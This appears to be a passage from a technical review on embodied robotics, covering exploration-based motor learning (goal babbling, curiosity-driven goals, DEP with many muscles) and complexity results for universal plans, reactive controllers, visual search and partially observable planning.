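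Wheeler defends robots like these by arguing that a special-purpose mechanism has its context built in. Franceschini's robot avoids Dreyfus's regress of contexts because it never has a collection of neutral facts to sort by relevance. Its map represents an obstacle only as a direction to avoid on the next movement, so everything on the map is relevant to the task. Wheeler calls this an action-oriented representation. He concludes that a robot can store some information about the world without causing the regress.

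Dreyfus objected that Wheeler had overlooked something more basic, a general familiarity with the world that doesn't consist of representations. In his view, people rely on it when they act skilfully and when they stop to solve a problem, and it draws their attention from one situation to another. This may describe human experience well, but it doesn't explain how to build a robot with the same familiarity. Wheeler can point to working machines, but they work only in the contexts people designed them for, so the problem of relevance across contexts remains.

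### Enactive AI

Learning is the most obvious thing missing from Herbert and Pengi. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) combines Brooks's idea with an emphasis on learning through action. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. In the enactive view, perceiving is a skill that consists partly of knowing how one's movements change what one senses. When people look left, for example, the things in front of them shift right in their field of view.

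Rafiee and Sutton want AI researchers to adopt four ideas from this tradition:

- An agent should learn continually from its own interactions with the world.
- Perception and action should develop together, because better actions reveal more and better perception improves the actions.
- An agent's own needs should determine what counts as success.
- The body should shape what the agent can perceive, instead of just carrying out its commands.

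The third idea might solve the relevance problem. A thirsty person notices the cup on the table, and someone whose papers are blowing away notices a paperweight. If a machine had its own needs, they might pick out what matters without a list from its designer. But needs alone aren't enough, since R1 needed its battery and still overlooked the bomb.

Rafiee and Sutton use a traffic light to explain why acting might teach a machine more than watching. A system trained on videos can learn that red follows yellow, but not how to stop the traffic or find the fault when the light breaks. They argue that an enactive system could intervene and explore instead. But it would still need relevant experience, and trying things at random in a junction to get it would be dangerous.

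Reinforcement learning already has some of the features Rafiee and Sutton want. The machine collects its own data and learns from the later consequences of its actions, but people usually choose the reward, and in many systems perception is still a separate step before action. Other researchers have tried rewarding a machine for improving its own predictions, which makes it depend less on a reward for each task. Rafiee and Sutton don't think any existing method provides full autonomy in the enactive sense.

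They present no experiment and acknowledge that they haven't made their four ideas measurable. They leave open, for instance, whether "self-maintenance" in a machine would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its skills up to date. They also ask whether a program that uses software tools could count as having a body. The claim about movement and sensation is easier to test, because a robot can record its motor commands alongside its sensor readings and learn to predict one from the other.

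## How does a robot learn to control its body by exploring?

The simplest method is motor babbling, in which a robot sends random commands to its joints and records what happens. To reach for a cup later, it searches its records for a command that put its hand near the cup's position. The robot needs a camera or another sensor to track its hand, but no measurements of its arm. However, the number of postures to try grows exponentially with the number of joints. A robot with twenty joints and ten settings per joint has 10²⁰ postures, and trying one per second would take more than three trillion years.

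### Why random commands teach so little

A robot doesn't have to try every posture. Similar postures put the hand in similar places, so the robot can fit a smooth formula to its records. However, random postures are a poor sample for this. Suppose a one-metre arm lying on a table has n links of equal length, and every joint can turn a full circle. Random joint angles point the links in unrelated directions, so the links largely cancel out and the hand typically ends up 1/√n metres from the shoulder. That is 22 centimetres with 20 joints and 10 centimetres with 100. A robot with such an arm could try random postures for years and hardly ever stretch it out.

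The formula can also give a wrong posture for a point even when every example for that point is correct. Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010) point out in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* that the average of two correct postures is often incorrect. For example, an arm with two half-metre links can reach a point half a metre out and half a metre up with joint angles of 0 and 90 degrees, or of 90 and −90. A formula fitted to both examples may return the average, 45 and 0 degrees, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 21 centimetres too far out and 21 centimetres too high.

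### Goal babbling

Rolf and colleagues' alternative is goal babbling, in which the robot learns to reach by trying to reach. The robot keeps an inverse estimate, a formula that takes a target position and returns joint angles. At first the estimate returns roughly the same "home" posture for every target. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. Pick some targets and try to move the hand in a straight line from one to the next, using the current estimate with a small random disturbance.
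2. Record the joint angles and the hand's actual position at points along the way.
3. Give each example a weight. The weight is low if the hand moved in the wrong direction, or if the joints moved a lot and the hand moved little.
4. Add the home posture as an example with full weight, and adjust the estimate to fit all the examples.

The weights deal with the averaging problem. If the estimate uses two conflicting postures for the same hand position, moving between them makes the hand either double back or stay still while the joints move. Both kinds of movement get low weights, so one family of postures comes to dominate. The home posture keeps the estimate from drifting into unusual parts of the joint space.

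The robot needs only one workable posture for each target, so the number of targets largely determines how much it has to explore. A ten-by-ten grid of hand positions has 100 targets whether the arm has three joints or fifty. More joints require more random disturbances, because the robot has to try small changes in every direction, but the number of disturbances grows only in proportion to the number of joints.

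Rolf and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-metre arm with between 2 and 50 joints, which had to bring its hand to a given height. They ran 20 trials for each number of joints, and all succeeded. After 10,000 rounds of practice, the 50-joint arm had an average error of about 2 centimetres. Learning to control the hand's position in two dimensions took longer, and they ran those tests for 100,000 rounds. In a simulation of a Honda humanoid, the program learned to move the right hand using the right arm and hips, and kept the left arm almost still.

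Thousands of rounds are quick to run in a simulation but slow on a real robot. A later version of the method learns during each movement instead of at the end of a round. Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2011) report in *Online Goal Babbling for rapid bootstrapping of inverse models in high dimensions* that a few hundred movements were enough even with very many joints. Rolf and Steil report in *Goal Babbling* that the number of movements needed to reduce the error to 10% rose only marginally between 2 and 50 joints. They also used the method on the Bionic Handling Assistant, a real robot shaped like an elephant's trunk, whose flexible body is hard to describe with equations.

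Infants seem to learn in a similar way. Rolf and Steil cite studies in which newborns moved their arms towards a visible object more often than away from it, months before they could grasp anything. Infants first reach successfully at about four months, with jerky, inefficient movements that they don't use vision to correct. These findings fit a learner that finds one workable solution and refines it later, though they don't rule out that infants also move at random.

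Goal babbling requires someone to choose a home posture in advance, and learning can get stuck if that posture leads the arm towards its joint limits. The original method also needs a set of targets that the robot can reach. *Goal babbling with unknown ranges* (Rolf, 2013) relaxed this requirement by having the robot choose directions to move in instead of fixed targets, and *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning* (Rayyes and Steil) applied the idea to a humanoid. *Explorative Learning of Inverse Models* (Rolf and Steil, 2014) proved that such exploration finds the best solution, but only when the relation between commands and results is linear, which it is not in real arms.

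A robot that keeps only one posture per target also loses the benefits of extra joints, such as the ability to keep its elbow away from a wall. *Local Online Motor Babbling* (2019) addresses this for an arm with 10 degrees of freedom and 24 air-powered muscles. The robot first learned to reach by goal babbling. Then, for ten selected goals, it searched near the muscle commands it had learned for others that reached the same place. This let it add alternatives where they were useful without exploring every combination of muscles.

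### Choosing goals by curiosity

A robot that doesn't know its own reach may waste most of its time on impossible goals. To avoid this, Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, had robots practise where their performance was changing. Choosing the goals with the largest errors would make the problem worse, because errors are always large for places the robot can't reach.

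Their program divides the space of goals into regions and scores each attempt, for example by the negative of the squared distance between the hand and the goal. It then calculates how interesting each region is from the most recent attempts there:

interest = |sum of older half of scores − sum of newer half| / number of attempts

Suppose the program looks at the last ten attempts in each of three regions. The first is out of reach and every score there is −9, while the robot has mastered the second and every score is 0. Interest is zero in both because the scores aren't changing. In the third region, the five older scores are −4 and the five newer ones are −1, so the interest is |−20 + 5| / 10 = 1.5. The program chooses about 70% of its goals from regions in proportion to their interest, 20% at random from the whole space, and the remaining 10% close to the worst result in an interesting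 region. Because interest depends only on the size of the change, the robot also returns to regions where it is getting worse, as it might after a joint breaks.

To move towards a goal, the robot uses the pseudoinverse of a Jacobian that it has estimated from its own records. If the hand doesn't move as predicted, the robot makes small random movements around its current posture to improve the estimate. This takes far fewer movements than motor babbling over the whole joint space. The Jacobian of an arm with 30 joints has 30 columns, so about 30 independent small movements are enough to estimate it near one posture, if the measurements are accurate.

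Baranes and Oudeyer compared four methods on simulated arms with 7, 15 and 30 joints. Two methods chose goals, either by interest or at random, and two chose motor commands, either by a similar measure of curiosity or at random. The program could choose goals from an area more than nine times as large as the area the arm could reach. With each method, the arm made 200,000 small movements before being tested on targets within reach. They repeated the whole experiment 15 times.

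With 15 and 30 joints, both methods that chose goals did better than both methods that chose commands, and choosing goals by interest worked best. With seven joints, random motor babbling did better than random goals for much of the experiment, because most of the random goals were out of reach. So with few joints, choosing goals may not work better than choosing commands unless the robot can tell which goals are worth attempting.

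Curiosity also failed when the range of goals was too large. The method learned well when the goal space was up to 100 times the size of the reachable space, but did worse than random motor babbling at 400 or 900 times. The robot has to sample a region before it can measure any progress there, and nearly all its samples were useless. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set rough limits on the goal space. The program also needs a suitable measure of distance from the goal, a rest position to return to and a rule for when to give up.

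They also tried the method on a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by an average of 20%. A camera covered more than three times the area the arm could reach. After about 57 goals, the robot mostly chose goals it could reach.

### Exploring to gain information

A robot may also explore to improve its predictions, without a goal. In *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, Little and Sommer (2011) studied an agent that estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Before acting, the agent calculates how much it expects the next observation to change those estimates, a quantity called predicted information gain.

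In one simulated world, there are ten states, and an action can lead to any of them. The agent begins by giving each result a probability of 1/10. After seeing one result, it raises that result's probability to 2/11 and lowers each of the others to 1/11, which gains it about 0.044 bits of information. If it has already tried the action 90 times and seen every result equally often, one more trial gains about 0.0006 bits, so the agent should try a less familiar action.

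A robot may have to plan several steps ahead to learn by exploring, because its body can be in only one place at a time. In mazes of 36 rooms, for example, an agent had to walk through familiar rooms to reach ones where it could learn more. Little and Sommer report that agents using their method learned faster than those using earlier methods in several kinds of world, and were then better at finding their way and collecting rewards.

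But the mazes had only 36 rooms with four actions in each, so the agent had just 144 sets of probabilities to learn, and Little and Sommer told it what general kind of world it was in. If every posture of a 20-joint arm were a separate state, the agent would need to learn at least 10²⁰ sets. Predicted information gain helps an agent choose what to try next, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets to learn.

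### Releasing joints in stages

A robot can reduce the number of possibilities by holding some joints still at first, as Bernstein thought human beginners do. If 20 joints have ten settings each, trying every combination would take 10²⁰ trials, but learning good settings for five joints at a time would take at most 4 × 10⁵. The lower figure holds only if the settings learned early remain good after the other joints start to move.

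In 2002, Max Lungarella and Luc Berthouze tested staged release with a small humanoid robot that hung from a frame and learned to swing by moving its hips and knees. The robot explored more efficiently when its knees were fixed at first and released later than when it used all its joints from the start. In 2004, they reported a version in which the surroundings affected the robot's swing in a more complicated way. To perform best, the robot now had to alternate between freezing and freeing its joints instead of releasing them just once.

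The second experiment suggests that early settings don't always remain good. Both experiments involved only two pairs of joints, so they don't test how much time the method would save on a body with dozens. Somebody also has to decide which joints to hold still and when to release them, unless the robot has a rule for doing so.

### Coordinated exploration with many muscles

Most reinforcement learning programs explore by adding random noise to their commands. This works badly with many muscles because their random forces mostly cancel, just as random joint angles rarely stretch out an arm. Suppose 100 equal muscles can each turn a joint with a force of 1 in either direction. If they all pull the same way, the total is 100, but if each chooses a direction at random, the total is typically about 10. With n muscles, the total grows as n if they are coordinated but only as √n if they act independently.

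Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, describe this effect with an equation for the variance of the total force F. If the maximum total stays the same however many muscles share it, the equation can be written as:

Var(F) = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)c

Here σ² is the variance each muscle would produce if it supplied the whole force alone, and c is the average covariance, which measures how much pairs of muscles vary together. With independent noise, c is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. With 600 muscles, the typical force is only about 4% of what a single equally strong muscle would produce. Making the noise stronger helps only up to a point because each muscle has a maximum force.

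Schumacher and colleagues solved this with differential extrinsic plasticity, or DEP, a rule that Ralf Der and Georg Martius published in 2015. DEP calculates muscle commands a from the muscles' current lengths s:

a = tanh(κCs + h)

The table C contains the strength of the connection from each length sensor to each muscle, κ sets the overall strength, and the function tanh keeps the commands within limits. The connections change according to the rule:

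τ dC/dt = −v(t) v(t − Δ)ᵀ − C

Here v is how fast each muscle is lengthening, Δ is a short delay, and τ sets how quickly the connections change. Suppose the triceps lengthens and the biceps shortens a moment later. The first term then strengthens the connection from the triceps sensor to the biceps, so the next time the triceps is long, the biceps pulls harder. Other muscles that bend the elbow develop similar connections, and soon they all pull together. The −C term makes old connections fade, and h gradually opposes any command that lasts too long, so the arm doesn't stay bent.

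This is a perception-action loop in which the body shapes the exploration. The robot doesn't have to try combinations of muscles to find those that work together, because moving the arm changes the lengths of those muscles together. With 600 muscles, C has 360,000 entries. The number of entries grows as the square of the number of muscles, not exponentially. DEP does require prior knowledge that muscles shorten when they contract and of which sensor belongs to which muscle.

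Schumacher and colleagues first tested exploration without any learning task. They took a simulated arm with two joints and replaced its two commands with 600, so that the average of 300 commands controlled each joint. They then recorded where the hand went in 50 runs of ten seconds. Only DEP covered the whole area within reach for every number of commands they tried. The comparison favored the other kinds of noise, because they tuned those separately for each case but tuned DEP only once, on a different arm.

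During training, they alternated DEP with MPO, a standard reinforcement learning program, letting DEP control the body for short periods. They also tested both versions with hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the hand reached as if it had been the goal. The table gives the average success rate over all of training.

| Reaching task | Muscles | MPO | MPO with DEP | MPO with hindsight | MPO with both |
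|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat arm | 6 | 62% | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Human arm | 50 | 50% | 72% | 65% | 82% |
| Ostrich neck | 52 | 0% | 42% | 88% | 90% |

DEP helped on its own in every task, but for the ostrich neck, nearly all the improvement came from hindsight. Like goal babbling, hindsight treats each movement as an example of how to reach wherever the hand ended up. It doesn't help in tasks without goal positions, such as hopping. In a hopping task that gave a reward only when the body's centre of mass rose above 1.08 metres, MPO alone never received a reward. With DEP, it learned to hop in four of five runs. In the fifth, it raised the body's centre of mass by lifting a leg above the shoulders.

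### Bodies with hundreds of muscles

The largest body that Schumacher and colleagues controlled in 2022 was a running ostrich with 120 muscles. In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested learning programs on a simulated human with 416 muscles. The 22 tasks ranged from standing still to climbing stairs and opening a door, and each program learned each task separately. The programs included SAC and PPO, which are standard reinforcement learning methods; DepRL, which uses DEP to explore; and DynSyn-SAC, which groups related muscles to simplify the commands.

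| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and posture (6 tasks) | 57% | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Walking, running and similar (6 tasks) | 81% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Terrain and objects (10 tasks) | 31% | 51% | 3% | 7% |
| Average success over all tasks | 52% | 48% | 13% | 3% |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |

The large gap between the two left-hand columns and the others is good evidence that coordination between muscles makes learning easier. Grouping muscles worked much better than exploring with DEP for walking and running, where the same patterns repeat, but DEP did better with terrain and objects and had at least some success on every task.

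Too much grouping can also make learning harder. Ou and colleagues tested a version that produced 16 to 128 numbers and converted them into 416 muscle commands. It learned better with 128 numbers than with all 416, but got worse with fewer than 128. An expert controller had supplied the examples for the conversion, so the program didn't have to discover the useful groups by exploring.

Ou and colleagues describe another way to simplify the commands, called Lambda-Hold. As in the theory that Latash favours, the learner sets the length at which each muscle begins to resist stretching, so it can issue new commands less often. They also mention Arnold, a 2025 program that uses a single policy for 14 tasks on several muscle-driven bodies, whereas the programs in the table had to start afresh for each task.

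Practice matters even for a model that knows a great deal about movement. Ou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly set 354 muscle activations in a body it had not trained on. The body fell after 0.75 seconds of walking, 0.80 seconds on stairs and 2.02 seconds of running. But the model had only one attempt at each task and could change its commands only five times a second, which is slow for keeping balance.

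A program can also move a simulated body successfully without using its muscles as a person would. Ou and colleagues compared simulated muscle activity with recordings from people. A controller that imitated human movements always failed on the stairs. After they added learned corrections and changed its rewards and timing, it always succeeded, but the average correlation with human muscle activity rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. These simulations can show that a way of exploring is efficient enough to learn a movement, but they are weaker evidence of how people learn it.

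### Inferring space from movement

The methods for reaching assume that the robot can already measure where its hand is. David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal asked in *Is There Something Out There?* (2003) how an agent could discover space itself if it didn't know what its sensors measured or what its commands did.

They relied on the fact that an agent can cancel some changes in its surroundings by moving. If a lamp moves to the right, the agent can restore its earlier view by moving to the right as well. It can't do this if the lamp changes from red to green. Changes that the agent can cancel by moving are changes in space, and it can count them in four steps:

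1. Send no commands, and find the sensors that stay constant while the surroundings change. These report on the body, so leave them out of the later steps.
2. Make small movements from one posture while the surroundings stay still, and count the independent ways in which the other sensor readings change. Call this number p.
3. Keep still while the surroundings change, and count again to get e.
4. Count once more while both change, to get b.

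The number of changes that movement can cancel is then:

d = p + e − b

Suppose an agent can shift its head along three independent axes, turn it about three axes, and move its two eyes relative to each other in two independent ways, so p = 8. Its surroundings can move relative to it in the same six ways as its head, and a lamp can change colour, so e = 7. When everything changes at once, the six shared ways count only once, so b = 9. This gives d = 8 + 7 − 9 = 6. A space with D dimensions allows D(D + 1)/2 independent rigid movements, so six movements imply three dimensions. A flat world would allow three movements, two shifts and a turn.

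Philipona and colleagues used simulated agents to show that the procedure can find this number however the commands and sensors are wired up. It avoids a combinatorial explosion because it counts independent directions of change rather than combinations of settings. An agent with 40 motor commands needs at least 40 small movements to try them all, but far fewer than 10⁴⁰. The procedure assumes that small movements have nearly linear effects, and that the agent can observe its surroundings both at rest and in motion.

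Gomila and Müller cite this paper to support their suggestion that the body and its sensorimotor loops could limit the explosion in both representation and movement. The paper supports the suggestion about representation, because the agent can describe changes in a great many sensor readings with six numbers. It offers much less support for the suggestion about movement. An agent that has learned that space has three dimensions would still have to learn, by a method such as goal babbling, which commands will bring its hand to a cup.

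Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, argues that a robot can doubt its map of the world and its own position on it, but must take for granted that it has sent a particular command. If the wires to its motors were swapped at random after every step, the command "forward" would have a different effect each time, and the robot could never build a stable map by exploring. A single permanent swap would do no harm, because the robot would learn what each command does with the new wiring.

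## Does the perception-action loop remove the explosion or move it?

Goal babbling works because a small change in an arm's joints moves its hand only a small distance, so each attempt provides information about many other postures. Without some such regularity, a robot that senses and explores can still face exponential growth in the size of its controller, the work needed to find that controller, or the number of trials it needs.

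### Ginsberg's counting argument

Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a plan that gives an action for every situation a robot can sense, so the robot only has to look up what to do. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that most such plans would be too large to build, even if working them out took no effort.

He assumed a robot with n yes-or-no sensors, whose readings can occur in any combination and are enough to determine what the robot should do. This gives 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot's only choice is whether to act, a plan has two options for each situation, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible plans. Three sensors give eight situations and 256 plans, and five give 32 situations and more than four billion plans.

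Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store these plans, assuming they were built from gates with two inputs and one output, which come in 16 types. Each input can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, so there are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits with g gates. For every plan to have its own circuit, there must be at least as many circuits as plans, which by his estimate takes on the order of 2ⁿ gates. That is about a million gates for 20 sensors and 10¹² for 40. Solving the formula exactly gives about 31,000 and 15 billion gates, but each extra sensor still nearly doubles the number.

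The count shows that most plans need large circuits, but the plan a robot needs could be one of the rare small ones. Ginsberg doubted this. He gave the example of a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan must give a move for each. Nils Nilsson, who had helped create STRIPS, had found a universal plan for this task. But he had assumed sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another, so most of the computation happened in the sensors rather than in the plan.

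Schoppers argued that stored reactions suit unpredictable places, such as a room where a baby keeps knocking over the blocks. Ginsberg replied that a person in that room would eventually try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. The best choice might depend on whose baby it was, so a plan that covered such decisions would need far more information than the positions of the blocks.

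Ginsberg limited his claim, accepting that a robot could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations and that approximate plans could work for activities such as walking. He also saw that his argument might seem to rule out planning programs, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. He answered that people manage to work out what to do, and that they can do this because the world behaves predictably.

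### Blockhead

Chapman used the same point against him. If the counting argument applied to every task, processing business records would also take exponential work. Real tasks have structure that lets a small circuit handle a huge number of cases. Chapman added that Pengi had some memory in its visual system, so it could respond differently to identical sensor readings, which a universal plan cannot do.

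To make his case, he wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks. Its controller has only 152 gates, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the image with visual markers and proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Find another block with the same letter and mark it.
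3. Move a marker to the top of whatever is piled on that block, and put the top block on the table. Repeat until the wanted block is clear.
4. Put the wanted block on the table, or on top of the copy if there already is one.
5. Move the first marker up one block and repeat from step 2. Stop when there is no block there.

Ten unwanted blocks can lie on top of the wanted one in 3.6 million orders, but Blockhead treats them all as the same case because it puts every unwanted block on the table. Chapman blamed the apparent explosion on representation. A program that names every block and records what each one rests on must distinguish arrangements that make no difference to its next move.

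The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which took its answers directly from the program's data about the blocks. Ginsberg could therefore say that Chapman, like Nilsson, had moved the work into the sensors. But finding a block by its letter is useful for many tasks and can be done in time proportional to the size of the image. The stronger objection is that stacking blocks never required a search. Blockhead, which Chapman himself called a trivial system for a trivial problem, refutes Ginsberg's example but doesn't show that harder tasks have equally small controllers.

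### Stored reactions

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a trade of space for time. A robot with a cache, or store of ready-made answers, uses more memory but responds sooner. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that give an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning.

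This distinction narrows the dispute, because the counting argument applies only to plans that cover every situation. Ginsberg objected to caches for a different reason. He thought that deciding what to do when no stored plan applied took the most computation, and looking up stored plans faster would not reduce it.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later disputed the assumption that sensor readings are independent. If block A is on block B, for example, it can't also be on block C, so many combinations of readings never occur. A world with N blocks has about Nᴺ possible states, but he found that the size of his universal plans grew only as N³. Doubling the number of blocks from nine to 18 therefore makes a plan about eight times as large, while the number of states rises from 387 million to about 4 × 10²².

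Schoppers attributed the saving to variables. A rule such as "if something is on the block you need, move it to the table" applies to every block, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each. Pengi's roles, such as the bee it is attacking, save space in much the same way.

### Small, fast and complete plans

Variables and markers help with blocks, but a planning problem with simple rules may still have no small universal plan. Jonsson and Bäckström studied how large universal plans must be in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), and Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström published a revised version, *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, in 2000. They asked for a plan whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, that chooses each action quickly, and that always reaches the goal if the goal is reachable.

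They proved that not every STRIPS problem has such a plan, unless a large family of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy collapses into a few, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The task is easy in principle if the plan can be either large or slow. A robot can quickly consult an enormous table, or it can run a short program that works out a new plan before every action, which moves the explosion from the description to the computation.

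The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle has n statements that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "the first is true, or the second is false, or the fifth is true". The robot must choose true or false for each statement so that every condition holds. All puzzles with n statements use the same set of actions. Some actions set a statement to true or false, and others tick off a condition that now holds. The goal is to have every possible condition ticked off, and those that aren't part of the puzzle start out ticked.

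A single universal plan would therefore solve every puzzle of that size. With 100 statements, it would take at most 8,000,200 steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign true or false to the statements. If each step were quick and the plan were small, it would solve these puzzles fast, which nobody knows how to do.

This is better evidence against a general remedy than Ginsberg's count, which mostly concerned arbitrary plans nobody would want. The actions in these puzzles have at most two preconditions and never make a fact false, so simple rules alone don't provide the structure Chapman relied on.

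Jonsson and colleagues found small, fast plans for problems in which the robot can undo every action. The robot chooses actions at random until it reaches the goal, with a small chance that it stops too early and misses a solution that exists. With 20 yes-or-no facts and 20 actions, the robot's world has about a million possible states, and their analysis guarantees only that the average number of actions needed to reach the goal is at most about 2 × 10¹³. The explosion can therefore move from the size of the plan to the number of actions the robot takes.

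### Is it easier to adapt a reactive robot?

Even if a good controller is small, somebody or something has to find it. *Ignorance is Bliss* (Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) analysed this problem for a simplified version of Brooks's subsumption architecture. The robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of open squares and obstacles. The squares come in several types, and the robot can sense which types are in view. Each layer has a trigger, such as "a red square is in view and a blue one is not", and a direction to move when the trigger is true. Links let higher layers block or override lower ones.

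Wareham and colleagues proved that, when a robot can make only some of the journeys on a map, it is NP-hard to find a limited number of changes that would let it travel from any open square to any other, even if it need not take the shortest route. This holds whether the changes use layers from a library or newly designed ones, and also when only the links between layers can change. Ten layers form 45 pairs, and each pair can have a blocking link, an overriding link or no link, so there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to connect them.

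The proof applies whether the changes come from an engineer, a learning program or evolution. None of them can have a method that quickly succeeds in every case, unless every NP-hard problem of this kind turns out to have a fast solution. More realistic worlds don't make the general problem easier, because they include these simple grids as special cases. But evolution doesn't have to be quick or succeed in every case. It can take millions of years, and species that fail to adapt die out.

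Brooks kept his robots small and his changes few by building each robot from a handful of layers, adding and testing one at a time. Wareham and colleagues showed that these limits don't make the problem tractable, even when combined with short triggers. Choosing layers from a library becomes tractable if both the library and the finished robot are small, but such a robot can't do much. It is also tractable if the robot distinguishes only a few types of square. For newly designed layers, their proof requires short triggers as well.

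"Tractable" here means that computing time can grow explosively with the number of types but not with the size of the map. A trigger can express at most 16 different conditions with two types but more than four billion with five, so the number of types may have to be very small.

Dreyfus criticised Brooks's robots for responding to only a few fixed features, but this limitation also makes such robots easy to adapt. Detecting more features lets a robot respond to more kinds of situation but also makes it harder to adapt.

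### Looking for something

Noticing more also makes vision harder. In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, Tsotsos (1989) studied how long it takes to find a target in an image. He considered a program that can test whether a set of pixels matches the target, but can't use knowledge of the target to choose which sets to test. Any set could be the right one, and an image of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ sets. Tsotsos proved that this version of the problem is NP-complete. If knowledge of the target can guide the search, the time grows only linearly with the number of items displayed.

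*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017) recounts an objection by Paul Kube, who pointed out that much faster methods exist for the unguided problem, although they aren't necessarily exact. Tsotsos replied that those methods depend on steps with no counterpart in the brain and that their timing doesn't resemble human performance. This reply makes the proof more useful for ruling out theories of human vision than for setting limits on what computers can do.

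People see without any sign of a combinatorial explosion, so their brains must be solving an easier problem. Most objects occupy one compact part of an image. An image with P pixels has 2ᴾ possible sets of pixels, but the number of compact patches grows only as P¹·⁵. For 100 pixels, that is about 1,000 patches. The saving is smaller for scattered things, such as a constellation or a flock of birds, which may require a slower search that combines several parts.

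Moving the camera can help, but not always. Tsotsos compared active and passive vision in *On the relative complexity of active vs. passive visual search* (1992). Bajcsy and colleagues explain that an active system can use what Tsotsos called a hypothesis sieve, which starts with a broad guess and narrows it with each image. Suppose a robot has to identify one of 1,000 objects. If the first view places the object in one of ten groups, the second in one of ten smaller groups, and the third identifies it, the robot makes 30 comparisons instead of up to 1,000. But if each view leaves most of the possibilities open, the robot may do more work than with a single image.

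The robot also has to choose where to look. Ye and Tsotsos proved that choosing the set of movements most likely to find an object within a fixed budget is NP-hard. A robot that visits five of 20 viewpoints, for instance, has nearly 1.9 million possible sequences. Ye and Tsotsos designed a strategy that was good enough instead of looking for the best one. Later versions found objects in unfamiliar surroundings on several robots, including the humanoid ASIMO.

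### When a robot can't see the whole situation

Planning actions with uncertain results is fairly easy if the robot always knows the exact state of the world. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), Bellman's dynamic programming takes a number of operations proportional to K⁴ when the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K. A problem with 100 of each would need about 100 million operations, which take a computer less than a second.

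A robot in a hotel corridor with identical doors has a harder problem, because it can't tell which door it is facing just by looking. The right action depends on what the robot has already seen and done. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible sequences, and the best plan may need a different action for each. If the robot always knew which of 100 places it was in, a table of 2,000 actions would be enough, one for each place at each step.

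The robot can replace its history with a belief, meaning a probability for every state it might be in. The belief keeps all the information in the history about the present state, but the probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so no table can list every belief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan under partial observation is PSPACE-hard, even if a given state always produces the same observation.

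Even when a robot can observe everything, planning is easy only if the number of states is manageable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that describing a world compactly as a list of yes-or-no facts dramatically changes how hard planning is in the worst case. For example, STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete even though the robot doesn't need to sense anything.

The problem is harder still if the robot doesn't know the starting state and can't sense it. Haslum and Jonsson (1999) examined this kind of planning in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) reports that they and Jussi Rintanen showed planning without observations to be EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Sensing can therefore remove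 part of the difficulty, because the robot no longer has to find one sequence of actions that works from every state it might be in.

Extra information doesn't always make the best plan easier to find, though. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard when an agent can see in advance where its actions would lead for two or more steps. The agent could ignore this foresight and plan as before, but it would miss opportunities that the foresight reveals.

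Informative observations reduce the difficulty. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) shows that if observations reveal enough about the state, errors in an old belief fade quickly. A planner can then use recent observations to find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical quasipolynomial function gives 2¹⁰⁰, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential one. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps are far too many to run, so the improvement is theoretical and not yet practical.

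### The combination lock

A planner is given the rules of its world, but a robot that has to learn them by acting can face an explosion in the number of trials. For example, a keypad with ten buttons and an eight-digit code has 100 million possible codes. If the keypad gives no sign of success until the last digit and each attempt takes five seconds, the robot will need about eight years on average to find the code. Each extra digit makes the search ten times as long.

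*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses a lock like this in a proof. The agent is in a hidden "good" state until it makes a mistake, after which it stays in a "bad" one. The two states look identical until the end, when only the good state gives a reward. Because the agent learns nothing along the way, the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible codes.

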